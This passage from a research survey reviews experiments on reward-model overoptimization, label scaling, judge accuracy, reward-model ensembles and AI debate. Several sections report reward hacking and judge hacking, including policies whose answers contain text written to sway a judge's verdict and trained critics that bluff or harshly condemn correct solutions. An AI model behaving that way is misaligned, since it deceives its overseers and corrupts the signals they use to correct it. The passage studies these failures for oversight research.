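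The proof limits the gain in two ways, and the tighter limit applies. The first limit comes from the KL budget. The starting policy is independent of the rewards, and moving $K$ nats away from it can shift the average reward by at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$. Minimizing this over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second limit comes from the labels. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. At best, the policy picks the highest-reward answer among about $2pM$, and the expected maximum of $N$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$.

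With $p=1$ and a KL budget too large to affect the bound, the bound is $4.94\sigma$ for 100,000 comparisons and $5.39\sigma$ for 1,000,000, so ten times as many labels raise it by about 9%. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises it more, by 14%.

The KL budget should grow with the number of labels, roughly as $\log(pM)$. With ten times as many labels, the budget should rise by about 2.3 nats, or about ten times as many samples in best-of-n. A larger budget adds no further improvement, while a smaller one misses some of the improvement the labels could support.

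To show that the bound is nearly tight, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which ranks those answers completely. When $K$ and $M$ are both large, this gets within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the bound. But comparing every pair is wasteful. With $p=1$ and no noise, 100,000 comparisons rank 447 answers this way, and the best of them is worth about $3.0\sigma$ on average. A knockout tournament with the same number of comparisons would find the best of 100,001 answers, worth about $4.4\sigma$. That is a bigger improvement than a tenfold increase in labels would bring. However, a tournament picks each pair using earlier results, and the theorem assumes that developers fix all the pairs in advance. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

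The theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. Its ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons. Raising that score raises the true reward by the same amount, so overoptimization can't happen. The bound also doesn't include the overseer's size, and it holds for every way of using the labels. In the three-way split, it describes estimation error for an overseer with no approximation or search error.

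Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. A fixed 4-billion-parameter policy generated the answers. The researchers tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any $n$, and fitted curves of the form $a+bf(M)$ to these peaks.

With noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation for every proxy size. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, it accounted for 99.2%, against 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. With labels sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, about a third of which differed from the noise-free ones, the fit was a little worse, at 95% to 96%.

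Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well. For the smallest proxy it reached 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. The returns to labels clearly diminish roughly logarithmically, but it is less certain which logarithmic curve is right. Because the fits have a free intercept and slope, they test the shape of the relationship but not the size of the bound.

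Setting $p=1$ in the calculation above is probably too pessimistic about new labels. Best-of-n with 8,192 samples uses about 8 nats. The label term in this experiment is meant to be the tighter limit at 300,000 comparisons, which requires $p$ to be below about 0.005. At $p=0.005$, increasing the number of comparisons from 100,000 to 1,000,000 raises the bound by about 15%.

Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and the exact solution to the KL-penalized problem, applied to the sampled answers, rather than training a policy. This helps separate the errors because it nearly eliminates search error among those answers, but it leaves open whether a real training run would follow the same law. They also chose $n$ by looking at the gold reward, which developers can't do.

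The numbers of prompts and updates also grew with the number of labels. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the data sets ranged from two prompts to 1,000. Each update of the proxy used 600 comparisons and training made one pass over the data, so the smallest data set allowed one update and the largest 500. Gao and colleagues' test with repeated data suggests that the number of updates isn't what matters, but that test only covered data sets near their threshold. Adding labels on the same prompts may well help less than the curve implies.

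### More accurate judges, worse policies

A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that reads two answers and writes down which is better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds in creative writing. Answer-only judges give their verdict immediately, and thinking judges write out their reasoning first.

Raychev and colleagues trained the gold model, an answer-only judge with 32 billion parameters, on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its verdicts on other pairs as labels to train proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against each proxy by online DPO, with the proxy comparing new pairs of stories from the current policy. The gold model compared saved versions of all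 the policies, and they converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

On the fixed set of stories, thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often than answer-only judges at every size. But they usually did worse as trainers. The table compares each run's best version, and positive numbers mean the answer-only judge did better.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of answer-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
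|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge won seven of the eight matches, and in five of them the interval for its margin excluded zero. Its average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Averaging each run's five best versions instead of taking the single best gave the same seven wins and an average lead of 107 points. Raychev and colleagues call the reversal an evaluator–rewarder gap.

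Policies that learned from thinking judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others. In one such run, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502.

In a separate test that used only thinking judges, Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250 (79.2% accurate) produced a better policy than the version from step 300 (82.3% accurate). This may be a negative estimation gap, where an overseer that fits the labels less well leads to a better policy. Search error could equally explain the result, because neither run reached an exact optimum.

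Increasing the judge's size helped, even beyond the size of the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the five best versions averaged 1,467 or less with the 4-billion answer-only judge, 1,513 with the 8-billion one and 1,630 with the 14-billion one.

 For thinking judges the pattern was less regular, and the 8-billion one (1,488) did slightly better than the 14-billion one (1,437).

A linear fit to all 16 runs associates each doubling of an answer-only judge's size with 136 more Elo points and each doubling of the policy's size with 176. For thinking judges, the figures are 116 and 119. The fit has six coefficients for only 16 runs, so these figures are rough descriptions, not predictions. The better split of parameters between policy and judge also depended on the kind of judge. With answer-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 1,645, while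 a 4-billion policy and an 8-billion judge scored 1,513. With thinking judges, the smaller policy and larger judge scored higher, 1,488 to 1,402.

Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't show that reasoning itself does harm, because the two kinds of judge differ in training as well as in format. Answer-only judges learned by imitating verdicts, and thinking judges learned by reinforcement learning. The gold model is also an answer-only judge from the same Qwen3 family as the proxies, so it may share preferences with the answer-only ones. Each setting has a single training run, and the intervals cover only uncertainty in the gold model's comparisons. When a different and much larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories in two of the settings, it chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, close to even.

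High gold ratings also didn't guarantee good writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only run began with the same line. A human reader would presumably penalize this repetition more than the gold model did, since the gold model compared only two stories at a time. The study is good evidence that a judge's accuracy on fixed data doesn't always predict its value as a trainer, but much weaker evidence that answer-only judges are better.

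### What accuracy predicts

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the link between accuracy and policy quality more systematically. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the training labels at random for each. Each of the ten then took a turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, for 90 pairs in all. For every pair they calculated

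$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the policies that result from optimizing the proxy and the gold model with identical settings. A value of 1 means that using the proxy cost nothing.

The rank correlation between this share and the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. The 90 pairs come from only ten models, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 90 independent pairs. Wen and colleagues' reward models differed only in their random label noise. Real reward models also differ in size, architecture and shared biases, and I expect accuracy to be less predictive among them.

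 That is a guess, but the studies further on fit it.

The choice of answers in the accuracy test also matters. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the test compared good answers with middling ones, and for best-of-n when it compared middling answers with poor ones. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO moves the policy further than best-of-n does, so the proxy has to be accurate on better answers. Subject matter also made a difference. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, but only at 0.15 with PPO results. Testing with five answers per prompt instead of two raised the overall correlations by about 0.02 to 0.03, which is within the margin of error.

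Wen and colleagues derived how a proxy's accuracy would determine how much it overoptimizes if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and they found clear exceptions to this relationship. As best-of-n used more samples, the gold reward hardly fell with one gold model but fell for nearly every proxy with another, although the proxies' accuracies were similar.

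The same thing happens with reward models that nobody degraded on purpose. *R-Align* (2026) took two generative reward models with comparable scores on three benchmarks, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

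*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of up to 72 billion parameters. The largest produced the best policy on a chat benchmark after a correction for style. Its policy also had about 3% higher accuracy on competition mathematics than one trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. On code, the choice of reward model made less than 1% difference. The small reward model tended to reward longer answers, so the policy's answers grew longer. Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, didn't reliably produce better policies.

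Low reward variance is one possible explanation. Another is that accuracy also counts harmless ranking errors, although the measure Shang and colleagues designed to correct for this was still a weak predictor. So far, the only dependable way to compare two reward models is to optimize a policy against each and measure the result.

### Ensembles and the mistakes their members share

The amount by which the members of an ensemble disagree gives some information about which error is at work. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this precise. Suppose that each of $J$ judges scores an answer as its true quality plus a shared error $c$ plus an individual error $u_j$, all independent. If $\bar e$ is the error of the average score and $D$ is the variance of the scores around their average, then

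$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula. Suppose five judges have shared and individual errors, each with a variance of 1. Their average has an error variance of 1.2, and their disagreement is 0.8. Now suppose five other judges have no shared error and individual errors with a variance of 2, so each judge's total error variance is the same as before. Their disagreement is 1.6, twice as high, but the error variance of their average is only 0.4, a third of the first group's.

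Analyzing the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share, because adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting the same amount from the shared error leaves the scores unchanged. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence about quality, and any noise in that evidence looks just like a shared error.

The error that judges share matters more under stronger optimization. When a developer keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, the expected loss compared with the truly best of them is at most $2\sqrt{2v\log n}$, where $v$ bounds the spread of the average score's error. Adding judges cannot reduce $v$ below the level set by their shared error, and going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises the bound by a factor of 1.7.

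Disagreement between ensemble members points to estimation error but doesn't capture all of it, because the members usually learn from the same labels. A few unlucky comparisons can mislead every member in the same way, producing an error that doesn't show up as disagreement even though more labels would remove it. To measure the whole estimation error, developers would have to train each member on a fresh sample.

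*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used a setting like Gao and colleagues' and found that combining reward models almost always beat using a single one. With best-of-n, overoptimization disappeared when the combined score was the lowest of the members' scores, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. The plain average still overoptimized when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, eliminating overoptimization also required a small KL penalty. But the labels came from a gold model, so they contained no human blind spots for the members to share.

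Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real preference data and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, with different random seeds, and fine-tuned each five times on the same preferences. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate. On summarization, the largest averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds ranked different summaries first out of 16 more than half the time.

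Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward model ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds. Summaries selected by such an ensemble beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, and it may have made some of the same mistakes. Evaluation by a language model not trained on those preferences showed more reward hacking in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

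Some failures persisted in every ensemble. After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but training for factual accuracy instead produced short summaries that avoided numerical errors by leaving out numbers. Every ensemble member rewarded these habits, so disagreement between members did not reveal them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member extrapolates in the same way.

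More data might still correct a shared mistake of this kind. People who saw a page of needless lists could mark it down, and a reward model trained on those labels might stop rewarding lists. The ensemble shows only that the existing labels weren't enough to correct the mistake in its members, not whether the remedy is better coverage or a better overseer.

Model judges from different developers share errors too. Afrin and Shihab estimate that four judges in one of their tests were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In another test, up to five judges chose among 32 answers that a very weak model gave to each school mathematics problem. Five judges overrated their chosen answers less than single judges did and picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often. The plain average of all five still picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had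 a correct answer among the 32. None of the five other ways of combining or selecting judges did measurably better.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) offers a partial way to find shared errors without an answer key. It counts contradictions that several models have in common, such as accepting two claims that can't both be true. The count gives a minimum for how much error the models share, but it misses shared errors that are consistent with one another.

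### What each study varied

The evidence is most consistent for using a larger overseer, which improved the final policy or delayed its decline for Gao and colleagues, for most of Raychev and colleagues' judges, and in *Nemotron-Cascade*. More labels also help, with returns that shrink roughly logarithmically. Longer optimization helps up to a point, which can only be located with a gold model. None of these studies compares the improvements at equal cost, and most change more than one thing at a time.

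| Study | Varied | Held fixed | Left confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Proxy size, labels, policy size, amount of optimization | Gold model; labels and policy while proxy size varied | Gold model and proxies share an architecture |
| Aouad and colleagues | Labels, label noise, proxy size, KL divergence | Sampled answers; comparisons per prompt | More labels meant more prompts and more updates |
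| Raychev and colleagues | Judge type and size, policy size | Gold model | Judge type and training method; gold model's own format |
| Wen and colleagues | Share of reversed labels, optimization method | Base model | Gold models also learned from altered labels |
| *R-Align* | Reward model | Starting policy and training set-up | Reward models' size and training |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | Reward model size | Starting policy | Benchmarks stand in for the true reward |
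| *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* | Rule for combining scores, label noise, model and data size | Synthetic gold standard | No human errors for members to share |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, reward model size | Preference data | Main evaluator learned from the same preferences |
| Afrin and Shihab | Number of judges, rule for combining scores | Candidate answers | One task and one weak model in the main comparison |

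## Debate experiments that vary the judge and the debaters' optimization

A debate can end in a bad answer because the judge can't follow a good argument or because the debaters have learned to win without making one. Researchers can tell these causes apart by changing the judge while keeping the debaters fixed, or by training the debaters against a fixed judge. Most debate experiments so far do only one of these.

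### Judges above and below a threshold

In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added mathematics to their earlier study of programming problems and grid puzzles. They again didn't train the debaters. In each of eight settings, the judge was a weaker model from the same family as the debaters.

Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct answers and recognizing wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1. The table compares a judge that reads only the answer, one that also reads the proposer's defence of it (consultancy), and one that reads a full debate.

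| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
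| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the judge is above a capability threshold that depends on the task. They count debate as an improvement over consultancy in five of the eight settings. In one of these, gpt-oss on mathematics, debate only undid the harm from the proposer's one-sided defence, since the judge did about as well when shown the answer alone. Judges did clearly better with debate than with the answer alone in four settings, where the judge was Gemini 3 Flash, Opus 4.5 or Qwen3.5-35B.

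The threshold depends on more than the judge's ability to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the grid puzzles by itself and gained a lot from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. In their earlier preprint, Elasky and colleagues identify two other conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says.

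Neither condition held for gpt-oss and the weaker Qwen pair on programming. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the Qwen critic was better by only 0.7 points. The judges also did less checking when they had a critic. gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Because both conditions failed in the same pairs, it's impossible to tell from these data whether a better critic alone would have helped these judges.

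This is mainly evidence about approximation error, since nobody fitted the judges to verdicts or trained the debaters. The debater changes along with the judge in every pair, so the evidence doesn't completely isolate the judge's effect. Pairing one debater with several judges would isolate it.

### Judges that copy the critic

The judges that gained from debate were also vulnerable to mistaken critics. Their recall, the share of relevant cases that a classifier picks out, was lower when the critic was wrong than when it was right. It fell from 0.875 to 0.466 for Qwen3.5-35B, from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss-20B, and from 0.775 to 0.522 for Qwen3-4B. Part of the drop comes from question difficulty, because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, even though they were prompted to verify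 the solution themselves.

That seems to conflict with their transcript review, in which Qwen3.5-35B checked the problem itself in 98% of its correct verdicts after a debate. But that rate excludes wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show how the judge behaves when the critic misleads it. The judges that benefited also ended up within three points of their critic's macro-F1, as we would expect if they mostly adopted the critic's view.

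Copying the critic is reasonable when the critic has no reason to mislead. In these experiments the critic could agree with the proposer, and it got no reward for getting a correct answer rejected. A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected in the comments that the setup was a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and that oversight research needs to test the adversarial case. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates weren't adversarial and said they hoped to train debaters under both kinds of rules.

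The same commenter was right to worry that macro-F1 favours judges that accept and reject about equally often. If half the answers are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it accepts half of them and about 0.40 when it accepts 90%. Consultancy makes judges accept more answers, so it would score worse than debate even if the judges' verdicts were equally uninformative in both.

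In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated what random judges would score with the same acceptance rates as the real ones. For Qwen3.5-35B on programming, the random scores differed by about one point, while the actual scores differed by 14. Debate also improved balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right and wrong answers, in the same five settings. The choice of metric therefore didn't create the effect, but it made some gains look large. On mathematics, the stronger Qwen pair gained 15.5 points of macro-F1 over consultancy but only 2.5 points of ordinary accuracy. The wording of the judge prompt also affected the gains. In the preprint, a simpler prompt cut that pair's gain on programming from 14.0 points to 7.3.

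### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, kept the debaters fixed and varied the judge more widely. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the accuracy of people who heard a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

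Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. The contrast between people and models in the paper's title is therefore about improvement, since people were less accurate than either model even after the debate. People also had much more room to improve because they started below the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit to people carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

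Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no group method significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges. When similar AI judges discussed a case in groups, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. Adding judges of the same kind may therefore fail to fix a weakness they share, as happened with ensembles of reward models.

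Human judges have exploitable weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studied debates in which one side's argument contained a bias. Among judges who didn't base their decision on inconsistencies in the arguments, 63% sided with the biased debater. Only two of the eight who did sided with it, but eight judges are too few to show how much this habit protects a judge. Sensing a bias didn't seem to help, since eight of the 13 judges who mentioned one still chose the biased side.

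### Training against a judge that never changes

None of these experiments shows what debaters learn when they are rewarded for winning. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an early training experiment, found that debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while consultancy training produced no such gain. But the debaters had to defend assigned answers, half of them wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate training improves a model's own answers.

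Kenton and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in August 2026. Their policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two thirds of the mathematics problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it. The runs without a critic showed the familiar pattern of overoptimization, in which reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

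The judge became worse at recognizing correct answers even though its weights never changed. Its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's answers contained text meant to sway the verdict rather than solve the problem. Only the amount of training changes within such a run, so the rise and fall shows the effect of search alone.

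With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so adding a critic recovered about 45% of the gap:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 0.45.$$

The 45% is rough because it depends on a single run with the answer key. If that run's true peak were 75.9%, the lower end of the reported interval, the recovered share would be about 65%. The interval probably understates the uncertainty, since its calculation assumes that repeated attempts at the same problem are independent. The two-point difference between the peaks matters less in practice than the later decline without a critic, since developers usually have no answer key for deciding when to stop.

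Some of the delay in judge hacking could come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. A baseline trained equally slowly would show how much this matters. Some evidence suggests that slower training isn't the whole explanation. When Kenton and colleagues matched earlier and later versions of the proposer and critic against each other, neither improved consistently after about 40% of training, and accuracy held steady from then on.

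Comparing runs with and without a critic doesn't isolate one error, because a critic can both shrink the approximation gap and change what the policy learns during training.

### Weakening the judge during training

Kenton and colleagues also varied the judge's capacity while the policy trained. They turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems by itself. With this weaker judge, training without a critic led to faster hacking. A critique helped, and letting the proposer rebut it helped more, bringing accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved with a critique alone.

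In preliminary tests, a rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues also found no benefit from rebuttals, but their critics had not been trained to win. Against the weakened judge, trained critics often bluffed, for example by claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. A rebuttal lets the proposer answer a bluff, which may be why rebuttals helped only with the weakened judge. The result supports both sides of the dispute over capacity, because a weaker judge does more harm under optimization, but a change to the debate's rules can make up for some of the weakness.

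Changing the policy's starting point had less effect. Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers and trained it with the usual rewards. Its accuracy began much lower but rose to a similar peak, with or without a critic, because correct solutions received more reward. This is mild evidence that search can recover from a bad start, though an instruction in a prompt is probably much easier to unlearn than a habit from earlier training.

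### When the critic hacks the judge

A critic can also exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a limit on critiques, the critiques grew longer, the critic soon won on almost every problem, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues explain in their summary that the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack.

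They solved this by penalizing visible critiques longer than a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, while still letting the critic reason privately at any length. The drawback is that some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues regard judge hacking as the default outcome of debate training with current models unless developers restrict the players.

In the oversight split, a word limit changes the rules and therefore the equilibrium. If the unrestricted game leads to a critic that wins regardless of the truth, that game has a large approximation gap, and more thorough training won't help.

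Even with the limits, the critics relied on emphasis and exaggeration. Late in training they rarely conceded, although their prompt told them to confirm correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues accept much of this behaviour, comparing the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. After training, they discard the critic and keep only the proposer's first answer, so a misleading critic does no harm as long as the proposer keeps improving.

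Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the critic failed to find errors or failed to convey them. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time with the answer key. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded for its own verdicts, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. It could evidently recognize errors, so the difficulty lay in persuading the judge. The judge may have been too resistant to persuasion, which is a limit of capacity, or its votes may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from quickly, which would make the difficulty partly a problem of search.

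### Better answers from a worse judge

A separate experiment in July 2026 shows how a proposer can improve while the judge deteriorates. It also trained one model as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics. One judge was a weaker model with 8 billion parameters, and the other was the 30-billion-parameter model that the debaters started from. The proposer's accuracy rose with both judges. With the weaker judge, its final accuracy was between those reached by training without a critic and by training on the answer key. With the stronger judge, the methods gave similar results.

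Meanwhile, both judges increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly and confidently. This happened later and less severely with the stronger judge, which suggests that more judge capacity slows judge hacking but doesn't prevent it, though each setting had only one random seed. Kenton and colleagues, who discuss the experiment as concurrent work, note that its policy had nearly mastered the problems before training, which left little room for improvement.

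The combination is possible because training depends on differences in reward between solutions to the same problem. In this example, the acceptance rates are invented and 80% of the solutions are correct.

| | Accepts correct solutions | Accepts wrong solutions | Verdicts that are right | Reward advantage of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic learns | 90% | 40% | 84% | 0.50 |
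| After the critic learns | 30% | 5% | 43% | 0.25 |

The judge goes from mostly right to mostly wrong, but a correct solution still gets a higher reward than a wrong one, so the proposer can keep learning, though more slowly. The incentive disappears only if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects every solution. Judge accuracy, which most inference-only experiments report, is therefore an incomplete measure of how well a judge would train a policy, just as accuracy was for reward models.

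### Best-of-n as a stand-in for training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-n sampling to imitate the effect of training on each player separately, because training runs are expensive and change both players at once. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals of each critique. After reading each exchange, the judge gave a probability that the solution was correct.

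From one such collection, they could calculate what would happen with any amount of optimization. If a solution ranks $r$ out of $N$, counting up from the worst, best-of-$n$ picks it with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

The first term is the chance that none of the $n$ draws ranks higher, and the second removes the cases where all of them rank lower. With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and about an 18% chance with ten. The critic follows the same rule with the ranking reversed, so it favours critiques that lower the judge's score. Each solution's value is its average score under that critic, and the proposer selects among solutions by value.

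The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater on 28 questions in programming, formal proofs and grid puzzles, chosen so that the model usually got them wrong but sometimes got them right. Without a critic, stronger selection raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 points, but on the programming questions it lowered accuracy while the judge's approval rose. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on programming and proofs. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles. It lowered accuracy on proofs, where giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate.

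Optimizing the critic made no detectable difference on average. A critic that answered once was about as useful as one optimized by favouring its harshest critiques. A stronger critic helps only if it lowers the scores of wrong solutions more than those of right ones. The optimized critic did this on five of the ten programming questions, because the strongest critiques included a concrete input on which the program failed. On another question, no critique included a working counterexample, and optimizing the critic did harm.

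A follow-up analysis posted with the study separates two effects of sampling more critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while selecting the harshest critiques added little except on programming with rebuttals. Much of debate's benefit in this setting may therefore come from having the judge score each answer several times, which doesn't require an opponent that tries to win.

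The study isolates search better than a training run does, because the judge and the sampled text stay fixed while the amount of selection varies for each player. But it covers only a small amount of search. By the usual formula, the best of 20 samples is at most about 2 nats from the starting policy. Selection also works on one question at a time and can only choose from text the model already produces, so it can't build up a trick that works on every question, like the one Kenton and colleagues' policies learned. The Arcadia researchers say that their data can't rule out a small benefit from optimizing the critic, and that it may appear only on harder questions or after more optimization of the proposer.

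Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that training a proposer against a frozen critic worked no better than training without a critic. Both results could be right, because a proposer that trains on thousands of problems has time to learn what a fixed critic misses, while a proposer sampled with best-of-n does not.

Whether training a critic helps may also depend on who checks its claims. *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026) found trained critics more effective than fixed ones for factual writing and code. The critic names a specific test that it expects an answer to fail, and an external validator runs the check. The critic earns its reward only if the answer fails, so it can't win by sounding confident. This shows what a trained critic can add when judge hacking is impossible, but debate is meant for tasks without such a validator, so the result doesn't show what a trained critic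 adds there.

### Rewards that match the theory

Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on the prover–estimator protocol in *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper. They designed the rewards to follow the theory. They trained the estimator to assign accurate probabilities to the prover's subclaims, and rewarded the prover more for finding subclaims the estimator got wrong. More capable language models supplied the correct labels. The questions came from a reading-comprehension test with known answers.

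Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. The prover's KL divergence from its starting point was almost flat, so training had barely changed the prover. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better than those with 1 billion.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and they call it structural rather than a matter of scale. In the oversight split, this would be a large search gap. But they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy labels as limitations. The prover updated only once every five rounds, or at most 20 times in a 100-round run. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim it was meant to break down, so it may have been too weak to play the intended strategy.

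Their abstract also describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is difficult to reconcile with a prover that barely changed. The experiment shows that correct rewards aren't enough to make small models learn the protocol. It provides little evidence about whether capable models would reach the equilibrium with more training.

### The missing test of estimation error

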